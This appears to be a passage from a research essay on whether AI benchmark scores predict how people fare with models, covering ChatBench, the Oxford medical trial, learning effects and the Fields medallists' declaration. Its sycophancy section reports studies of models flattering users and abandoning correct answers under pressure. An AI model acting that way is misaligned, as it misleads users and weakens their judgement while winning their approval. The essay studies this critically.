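Even if a benchmark measured a model's accuracy perfectly, users would still have to decide which answers to accept. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this decision with a game. Paid online workers watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Workers could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

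Workers earned more when the AI system's mistakes followed a simple rule, such as always being wrong about small circles, than when the rule was more complicated. Randomness also made the mistakes harder to learn. When the system was usually wrong about one kind of object and occasionally wrong about the others, only about half the workers made the best choice, and they barely improved with practice. Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can produce different results for the people using them.

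Under the same payoffs, a less accurate model could be more useful to work with. Suppose there are 100 objects, and 20 of them are small circles. Model A is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the objects. Model B is right 80% of the time, and all its mistakes are on small circles.

| What the user does | Earnings with Model A | Earnings with Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 200 cents | 0 cents |
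| Uses the button for small circles and accepts the rest | 160 cents | 320 cents |

With Model A, the user does best by accepting everything, which earns 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents. With Model B, a user who has learned the rule accepts the 80 correct answers and earns 320 cents. Model A would have to be more than 96% accurate to beat that. At 80% accuracy, accepting everything from Model A would earn nothing, the same as ignoring the model and using the button every time.

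Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, turned this idea into a training method. In their model, a rational user accepts an answer when the AI's confidence is at least

a − λ / (1 + β)

where a is the user's own accuracy, λ is the cost of doing the task unaided, and β is the penalty for a mistake, all relative to a reward of 1 for a correct decision. If a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the user should accept answers with a confidence of 75% or more. Extra accuracy below that threshold is wasted because the user will do those cases anyway. The researchers therefore trained AI systems to maximise the expected payoff for user and AI together, even at some cost in accuracy.

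The results were less convincing than the theory. Expected payoff rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the payoff calculated from the systems' right and wrong answers fell in 9, including all 8 that used real-world data. The users were also simulated. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite Bansal's work as showing that maximising a model's accuracy can make a human–AI team do worse. *Beyond Accuracy* describes an earlier study of software updates that supports this claim better. In that study, a more accurate new version could hurt a team's performance if it made mistakes in cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

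One good reply is that the advantage of a predictable model shrinks as models approach perfect accuracy, because there are fewer mistakes to predict. Another is that workers in the game found out at once when they had accepted a wrong answer, while someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a tax rule may never find out. Without that feedback, a user may be unable to learn Model B's rule, and a user who can't learn it is better off with Model A.

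If the argument succeeds, claim 2 fails, because people may do better with the lower-scoring model. Claims 1 and 3 then fail too, since both imply that users of the higher-scoring model do better. Claim 4 requires that a fairly high score guarantee some gain over working without the model, and the 80% version of Model A shows that it doesn't.

### Scoring people and AI together

If a model's score can't show how well people work with it, one solution is to score the person and the model together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call this a centaur evaluation in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. A person and an AI do a task together, under rules that set who takes part, what each can see and do, and how to score the result.

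*AI should not be an imitation game*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page about the project, expresses performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of text or computation the AI may use and L is minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the user-alone score, and setting L to zero gives the AI-alone score. In the first section's invented example, the person and Model A together scored 20 points higher than the person alone but 20 points lower than Model A alone.

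Haupt and Brynjolfsson hope that such scores will encourage developers to build systems that help people rather than replace them. That goal differs from finding out whether users benefit. Someone who only wants a finished piece of work might do best to leave it all to Model A, and a centaur evaluation would show this as readily as it would show a person and a model working well together.

The main objections to testing with people are cost and reproducibility. Recruiting participants takes much longer than running a program, and their skill and motivation vary. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore keep ordinary benchmarks for basic screening, use simulated people during development, and bring in real participants as the system approaches release. They warn that simulated people probably show too little bias, fatigue and variety to replace real ones. They also note that tests of dangerous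 capabilities already examine people and AI together, because testing the AI alone could greatly underestimate the danger.

The Stanford lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations, and those scores could become targets too. One option the lab lists is to let entrants bring their own human participants. A company could then raise its score by recruiting skilled people. Reporting how well the same people do without the AI would make that easier to spot.

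## The view that benefit is what users can understand and do afterwards

On a third view, benefit is what users understand and can do later, and the way to measure it is to test them without the AI. Even a centaur evaluation ends when the person hands in the work done with the AI, so it doesn't measure this. All four claims about benchmark scores concern the results people get while they have the model, so they could all be true of a model that leaves its users less capable.

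### Effects with a technology and effects of it

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which appear when the person later works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a metronome. Playing the piano more rhythmically while the metronome ticks is an effect with it, and keeping better time after switching it off is an effect of it.

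Most trials of uplift measure an "effect with" AI, which is the difference it makes to people's performance while they use it. To measure an "effect of" AI, which is the difference it makes to what people can do afterwards without it, researchers have to give both groups an unaided test. The two effects can point in opposite directions. In a hypothetical trial, students with a chatbot score 80 on practice exercises and a control group scores 60. A week later, when neither group has a chatbot, the first group scores 45 and the control group scores 55. The effect with the chatbot is +20 points, and the effect of the chatbot is −10 points.

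Salomon and colleagues argued that both effects depend on the user's "mindful engagement". The same chatbot might therefore help a student who questions each step but not one who copies the answer. They also set out two views of ability, one in which it belongs to the person and one in which it belongs to the person and machine as a joint system.

In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) describes a student who has a well-organised notebook about the events of 1066. Most theories of learning count only what is in her head, but Perkins suggests counting the student and the notebook as one system, and asks why it should matter where the ideas are if she can reach them easily. Under this "equivalent access hypothesis", what matters is which knowledge a person can get at, in what form, how quickly, and what they can build from it. By that standard, someone who always has a good chatbot available may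 lose little by forgetting what it can tell them.

Perkins makes an exception for what he calls higher-order knowledge, which includes strategies for solving problems and a field's ways of explaining and justifying its claims. He thinks people should generally carry this knowledge in their heads because they use it almost continuously and in many different places, it changes slowly, and it takes up little room compared with a subject's facts. For example, an engineer can look up the strength of steel in a table, but has to know which measure of strength matters for the bridge.

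A chatbot on a phone weakens the point about places, since it can offer strategies as well as facts almost anywhere. It weakens the point about continuous use less, because the user still has to notice there is a question to ask. Perkins also warns that people don't automatically make good use of a tool. When students got word processors, they mostly corrected spelling and made small style changes, while experienced writers used them to restructure their drafts.

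### When to give help and when to withhold it

A tutor has to decide how much to explain, because explaining every step leaves a student little to practise and explaining nothing may leave the student stuck. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007, in work on Cognitive Tutors, teaching programs that choose problems for students and help them through the steps. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes it as a central dispute between people who favour direct instruction and people who favour discovery. LearnLab expects neither side to win, because the right amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows. A beginner may need to see a fully solved equation, but after seeing ten, the student should probably try one.

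Most benchmarks can't register this choice. On MATH, for example, a model that replied with a well-chosen hint would score zero.

### The case for simply giving the answer

Many people who ask a question don't want to learn how to answer it. An accountant hasn't failed just because the client still can't fill in a tax return, and modern life would be impossible if everyone had to master everything they relied on. Perkins wanted people to keep higher-order knowledge in their heads, but he also points out that managers learn to delegate decisions to capable subordinates, and that someone assembling a stereo does best to follow the instructions. Withholding an answer from an adult who has asked for it can also be paternalistic, because the developer is then deciding what that person ought to learn.

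People can misjudge which skills they need to learn. A student, for example, may not know which parts of algebra the next course will require. Someone who depends on a chatbot is also at risk if it becomes unavailable or gives an answer they can't recognise as wrong. How much these problems matter depends on the user.

The case for judging benefit by what a student can do later is very strong for homework, because the teacher already has the answers and sets the problems only so that the student will learn. A direct answer can still help the student learn. For example, a physics student stuck on one line of algebra may learn more physics if a chatbot supplies that line. Perkins also cites research in which slow learners of arithmetic benefited from timed drill, which gave them almost no choice in what they did. Classroom trials are needed to determine whether chatbots help or harm learning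 in practice.

A patient with crushing chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance, and nearly all the benefit comes from that answer, whether or not they can explain a heart attack next week. A patient with diabetes, however, makes decisions about food and insulin every day and may have to recognise low blood sugar when they are too unwell to type. A correct reply that teaches them nothing is therefore worth much less than one they can apply the next time.

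A lawyer who has a chatbot turn meeting notes into a standard letter loses little, because she has already written hundreds of them. She can spend the time on something harder, and she will probably notice a missing clause. A trainee who delegates the same letter gets an equally good result but may never learn what to look for. Yet even review by experienced people does not guarantee quality. In Merali's second experiment, professionals using the strongest models handed in worse work than those models produced alone. If that is common, the judgement a profession wants to preserve may be worth less than its members suppose, at least on short written tasks.

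### When people prefer the answer that serves them worse

Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, show that users' reports of whether an AI helped them can be misleading. Asking users is appealing because they want different things.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

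Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma from the forum and read either an affirming reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed people's ratings compared with the other replies.

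| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the AI again for similar questions, according to the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Neither the tone of a reply nor its label significantly changed its effect on people's judgements.

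The effects were smallest in the live chats, the most realistic setting. It is also harder to say that these participants were worse off, because nobody had established who was to blame and some may not have owed an apology. All three experiments measured what people said they would do right after a single exchange.

People also choose flattery after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. Those who picked it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice had given the most useful advice.

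Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with both benchmark scores and results. They used instructions to make GPT-5.4-mini objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and kept an ordinary version without these instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer on the TruthfulQA benchmark, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

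They then randomly assigned people to the four versions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails, one of them a complaint about the wrong headphones, and revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback from the AI. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the four groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their final emails, as graded by another model, or in how often they changed their opinions.

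Approval was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and accuracy under pressure did not reliably predict what people achieved. Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version in each study, so they could easily have missed modest differences. A complaint about headphones also gives a sycophantic model few chances to endorse a false claim.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. It found clear sycophancy in an ordinary model, but talking to the model still made people more accurate, on average, on questions with a correct answer. It also made people's choices more alike, though a more sycophantic version of the model had less of this effect. The study found little sign that users' choices push AI towards more harmful flattery, whereas Cheng and colleagues fear that users' preference for flattery gives developers a reason to keep it. The findings on judgement are compatible,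 because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a franker one, and a flattering adviser can be better than none but worse than a frank one.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

Mathematicians have had a similar argument about their own profession. AI models can now solve major open problems, and on September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how companies use such problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

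The medallists argue that when people solved a famous problem, they nearly always needed new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI can deliver the solution without anyone going through this process. The medallists see the same risk in other professions, where years of training have produced understanding as well as finished work. A solved problem may therefore be becoming a less reliable sign of understanding, much as correct homework is when a chatbot has written it. The declaration doesn't measure how much understanding mathematicians have lost so far, and the medallists accept that AI could also speed up genuine study.

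Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying at about 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes, and likewise for all higher powers. He wrote out the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), took the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and found that the next row was constant (6, 6). He got no closer to a proof, but the attempt helped him understand difference sequences much better when a teacher later covered them. If a chatbot had explained the theorem at once, he might not have gained that understanding.

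Gowers declined to sign because he doesn't accept that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, others want the reverse, and he thinks having both has been good for mathematics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, so machine-checked proofs give them more to build on, and that understanding is partly "a luxury". His argument is persuasive for someone who only needs to know that a result is true, but less so for a student, who needs to learn to judge which results matter.

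Other replies accept the medallists' goal but dispute their remedy. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues for preserving people's ability to understand mathematics, but not for keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations", as they have for proofs of open problems. That would reward understanding more directly, but departments would need a way to judge explanations.

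### Where the three views disagree

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a lawyer should want to write her own letters, and no trial can settle that. But the views also lead people to expect different answers to five factual questions.

1. Do differences in benchmark scores survive when people use the models? Defenders of benchmarks expect at least the order of the models to hold. Critics expect incomplete questions and misplaced trust to shrink the differences or even reverse them.
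2. When people do worse with a model than it does alone, does the loss shrink as models improve? It should if better models ask for missing details and explain themselves more clearly. It may not if the cause is how people decide what to believe.
3. Do gains at work follow scores? Defenders expect higher-scoring models to make workers faster or better, while critics expect this mainly where the job resembles the benchmark.
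4. Do ready answers harm learning? People who define benefit as later ability expect lower scores on unaided tests when answers replace practice. Others expect a clear, correct answer to teach something too.
5. Are better problem solvers better tutors? A tutor has to know the subject, which favours the higher-scoring model, but must also judge what a student has misunderstood and how much to leave unsaid.

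## Whether test scores predict how people perform with the same model

The most direct way to test whether differences in benchmark scores persist when people use the models is to give the same questions to the models alone and to people using them. Chang and colleagues did this in ChatBench with 396 MMLU questions and two chatbots. The chatbots helped people in most subjects, but the models' own scores did not predict well how people performed with them.

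### How ChatBench worked

The questions covered elementary, high-school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios. One of the mathematics questions asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. (It is 559.)

Chang and colleagues recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, an online work platform. They randomly assigned each person a subject and either OpenAI's GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Participants saw only the label "AI Chatbot", not the model's name.

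Each person answered three questions alone in Phase 1 and nine more with the chatbot in Phase 2. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. People in the answer-first condition tried each Phase 2 question alone before opening the chat, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers before and after using it. People in the direct-to-AI condition had the chatbot from the start, which is probably closer to ordinary use.

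Participants earned $5.00, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. In pilot studies, the bonus raised accuracy by only about 3 points. The researchers asked people not to use other tools and prevented them from copying and pasting the question, reasoning that someone with a real question usually has it in their head, not on the screen. However, this made participants more likely to leave out parts of the question than, say, a student who can paste in a homework problem.

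There were two main ways of scoring the models alone. In letter-only scoring, which some public leaderboards use, the model has to reply with a single letter. In free-text scoring, the model gets the question and the answer options without instructions and replies as it would in a chat. GPT-4o then extracts the final answer. The choice matters most in mathematics, because a model that may write only one letter can't show its working. Llama scored 43% on elementary mathematics with letter-only scoring and 88% with free text.

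### Scores with and without the chatbot

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The letter-only scores are from prompts that included five solved examples.

| Subject and model | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with model, direct-to-AI | People with model, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths, GPT-4o | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
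| Elementary maths, Llama | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| High-school maths, GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| High-school maths, Llama | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| College maths, GPT-4o | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| College maths, Llama | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
| Physics, Llama | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
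| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

Letter-only scores differed from the user-AI scores by 21 points on average, and free-text scores differed by 10. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct these errors, because the scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. People using GPT-4o scored well below the model alone in physics and mathematics. People using Llama scored about as well as the model alone in elementary and high-school mathematics, and more than 20 points above it on moral scenarios. They might have done better on the moral scenarios without Llama, although the difference could be due to chance.

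GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank from 25 points in free-text scoring to 9 among direct-to-AI users and 5 among answer-first users. In college mathematics, the gap shrank from 32 points between the models to 6 or 4 points between their users.

Luck accounts for a little of this. Averaged over the five subjects, the people who got Llama scored about 3 points higher on their own than the people who got GPT-4o. After subtracting each group's user-alone score, GPT-4o's users gained about 12 points more than Llama's in direct-to-AI and 9 points more in answer-first. Even with this adjustment, more than half of GPT-4o's lead disappeared.

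### Why users and models score differently

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, with the user typing in nearly the exact question, the model answering it, and the user submitting that answer.

To find out why users got questions wrong that the model could answer, the researchers looked at conversations in which a user gave a wrong answer to a question that the same model had answered correctly all 50 times they asked it. There were over 300 such conversations with GPT-4o. In most of them, the model never gave the user a clear correct answer. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. In the other 36%, it gave the right answer, but the user submitted something else.

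In most of these conversations (69%), the user's first real message was not close to the original question. People often asked something related but ambiguous, such as a math problem that left out a crucial detail. For example, someone might ask which numbers round to 500 without listing the four answer options. The chatbot could correctly reply that whole numbers from 450 to 549 do, but the person would still have to check the options and could make a mistake.

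Users also correctly answered some questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the right answer to the user's version of the question. In others, the model never gave the right answer, but the user chose it anyway. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since there were only four options, but users overrode Llama's mistakes more often than GPT-4o's.

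The chatbots helped on balance. In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Vague questions narrow the gap between the models because the stronger model has more correct answers to lose. Users who catch mistakes also narrow it, because the weaker model makes more of them. The gap shrinks further when people rely on their own knowledge. If they took the model's answer on 40% of questions and answered the rest themselves, a 25-point gap between two models would shrink to 10 points, even without the other two effects.

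### How far the scores fail to predict

Chang and colleagues conclude that AI-alone accuracy "fails to predict user-AI accuracy". This is right for claim 1, about the accuracy users reach, and claim 3, about the size of the difference between models, but it is too strong for the other two claims.

As part of their evidence, the researchers compared users' and models' accuracy on individual questions. If the models' scores predicted users' scores well, users would do best on the questions the model did best on. The correlation was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. Only a few people answered each question in each condition, so the correlation would probably fall below 1 even if users were exactly as accurate as the model. To estimate how high it could be, the researchers simulated users with the model's accuracy on every question, drawing as many answers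 as the real users had given. The correlation for these simulated users was between 0.88 and 0.94.

A correlation of 0.45 is far below that, but it still means that the models' scores account for about a fifth of the variation in users' scores from question to question. The correlation with users' improvement was lower, at 0.26 or 0.27. It is also harder to interpret, because an improvement is the difference between two imprecise scores, and Chang and colleagues don't report how high the correlation could have been.

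Customers also choose models rather than individual questions, and averages over a whole subject are less noisy. In nine of the ten rows of the table, people did better with the model than alone if its free-text score was higher than theirs, and worse if it was lower. The exception was GPT-4o on moral scenarios, where the two scores were almost equal. Several of these differences were small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that a model's score is a fairly good guide to whether people do better with it than without it (claim 4), provided we also know how people do alone. The model's score isn't enough by itself, since Llama's 64% in high-school mathematics went with a clear gain and GPT-4o's 72% on moral scenarios did not.

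Claim 2, about the order of models, largely held in the one comparison ChatBench could test. GPT-4o's users scored higher in every subject in the direct-to-AI condition, and higher or equal in the answer-first condition. But with only two models, a random guess would get the order right half the time. The two models were also far apart, and customers often choose between closer ones. An early pilot included a third model, GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers dropped it because its users' accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of GPT-4o's users. With 100 people spread over three models, the pilot could easily have missed a real difference.

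### Rankings in studies with more models

In an earlier study of four models, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 342 people quizzes drawn from a pool of 30 MMLU questions on subjects such as nutrition and US foreign policy. Each person answered half the questions with one model's help and half without. The model that did best alone, an OpenAI model the researchers call TextDavinci, also had the most successful users, who got 69% right. Users of the other three got between 48% and 54%, scores too close together to rank reliably.

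In some subjects, the order reversed. On nutrition, users of the model that scored worst alone performed best. On US foreign policy, users of the model that scored worst alone did better than users of the one that scored best. Lee and colleagues say such results were a minority, and with six questions per subject, some reversals would occur by chance. The study therefore modestly supports claim 2 when one model is well ahead.

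Lee and colleagues also had people solve crosswords with the same models. People rated TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the others, but it clearly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles. The researchers suspect that people found even its mistakes helpful because they were fluent and confident.

*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to office work. In the study, 112 people answered nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. They could read the manual or ask a chatbot that searched it for relevant passages. The chatbot used a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. People did significantly better with the 8-billion model than with the 3-billion model, but there was no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion models. A company that has to run a model on its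 own computers might reasonably choose the 8-billion model for this job.

With all three models, people using the chatbot scored higher than the chatbot did alone when given each question once, word for word. Unlike the participants in ChatBench, they could paste in the question, and most began that way. If the reply was unhelpful, they split up the question or gave the chatbot a passage they had found. This suggests that users can make up for a weak model when they can check its answers against a source. Froma and colleagues had no group working from the manual alone, so their study can't show whether any of the chatbots helped.

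### Correct answers and helpful answers

Even when a model receives the whole question, a reply's correctness and its usefulness can differ. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked people ranging from undergraduates to mathematics professors to prove university-level theorems with three OpenAI models. The participants didn't know which model they were using, and they rated each reply from 0 to 6 separately for mathematical correctness and helpfulness.

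Across 261 interactions, ratings for correctness and helpfulness tended to rise together, and participants most often preferred GPT-4, the newest of the models. But one GPT-4 reply with several critical errors received only 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness. It had the structure of a correct proof and mentioned a theorem the participant could use. Other replies were completely correct but not very helpful, sometimes because they were too long.

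A benchmark that checks final answers would miss this, and its questions would also differ from the ones participants asked. Some participants pasted in the whole problem, but others began by asking for a definition, a general fact or a single step. Someone who wants a definition may do equally well with a model that can't complete the proof. However, Collins and colleagues measured what people thought of the replies, not whether they ended up with better proofs.

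### Whether people and AI do better together than either alone

ChatBench's users mostly scored lower than GPT-4o did when it answered alone in free text. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that people and AI together achieve more than either would alone. But its main analysis covers 667 ChatBench participants, so the two findings rest on the same evidence.

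They estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

where each question also has one difficulty for people alone and another for people with AI. This separates a person who is good with AI from one who happened to get easy questions. The two abilities were only moderately correlated, at 0.34, so the people who did best alone weren't always the ones who did best with AI. Each person had answered only three questions alone, which makes that estimate uncertain. Among people who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64.

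By this method, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16. Riedl and Weidmann gave 29 and 23 points on the project page for an earlier version, so the figures depend somewhat on the details of the analysis. They see no clear advantage for either model, because the ranges of uncertainty overlap. But GPT-4o does better in another calculation in the 2026 version, which estimates the share of answers that would change from wrong to right, minus the share that would change from right to wrong. The result is 20% for GPT-4o and 12.7% for Llama, with ranges that don't overlap. This difference fits claim 2 better than the idea that the two models are equally useful.

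The case for synergy is weaker than it looks, because much of it relies on scores from tests where the model could reply only with a letter. Riedl and Weidmann put GPT-4o's own accuracy at 71%, below the roughly 78% that its users achieved in the direct-to-AI condition. But GPT-4o scored about 87% when it answered in free text, which is closer to what users see, so its users did worse than the model. The same problem affects Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people improved even on questions the AI "could not solve alone". Llama failed many mathematics questions when it had to reply with one letter, but could solve them when it could write out its working, as it could in the chats.

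One of the paper's other tests does use free-text scores, on questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong alone. People with AI did 4.6 points better on these than they would have by always going with whichever of the two was more likely to be right. This is better evidence that conversation can add something, but the effect is small and comes from a subset of questions.

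Riedl and Weidmann also asked why some people do better with AI. They had a language model rate people's messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what the chatbot knew or needed to know, such as mentioning being a beginner in physics. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but not reliably better alone. Thinking about what the chatbot knows could be a skill worth teaching, or detailed messages may get better replies whatever the writer was thinking. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

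### Newer models and harder tasks

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b are now far behind the best models. Better models may prompt users for missing details instead of guessing, which would remove one of the main causes of lost answers in ChatBench. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests 20 newer assistants in conversation, including GPT-6 Astra, but its users are simulated, so it can't show whether real people lose fewer answers with these models.

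Two studies of people without specialist training suggest that the problem persists with models newer than those in ChatBench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using language models with the models alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the models alone scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. But on HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, the assisted novices scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best model alone. The same people with the same kind of help can therefore do better or worse than the models alone, depending on the benchmark.

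Answering questions about biology is also easier than doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, where access to language models did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. The models did help people grow cells in less time and with fewer attempts, but people who used the models more didn't do better. One possible explanation given in the study is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask.

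## Why correct medical knowledge often fails to reach the user

In ChatBench, people often missed a correct answer because they left a detail out of their question. Someone who feels ill can easily leave out details too, because they may not know which symptoms matter. In a large randomized Oxford trial, language models identified nearly every illness when given the full case, but people who used the same models did no better than people without them.

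### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults to act as patients. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised each one until they agreed on whether the best course of action was self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache, and the listed conditions include subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain.

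The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as a correct answer if at least one was on the doctors' list.

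| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

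The control group did better than the models' users at naming conditions, so uplift on this measure was negative. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the models' users, which implies that a little under half of the control group succeeded, compared with about a third of the models' users. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions the doctors had flagged.

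The four groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. Across all of them, people chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This result probably matters more to patients than the one on diagnosis, because a doctor can work out the diagnosis once the patient has gone to the right place. The models could also help less with this choice, since on average they chose the right action only 56.3% of the time when working alone.

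The scoring may exaggerate how much worse people using a model did at naming conditions than the model alone. It favored long lists, which a model can easily produce, while participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But that can't explain why people with a model did worse than people with a search engine, unless the search engine group wrote much longer lists.

### Where the correct answers were lost

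Averaged over the three models, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's final answer.

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario, for example, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

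The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In two conversations, the model began with correct suggestions and added wrong ones as the user gave more details.

In one example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The model may therefore have responded sensibly to a difference that the first user didn't know was important. Even so, it would have been much safer to ask how quickly the headache had started.

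When a relevant condition did come up, users often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. Some relied on how the model sounded, and one participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

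People without medical training may also struggle to tell a better answer from a worse one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated answers from three 2025 models to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The lay people rated the models about equally, but the physicians saw differences.

The Oxford participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, but their results did not match this enthusiasm.

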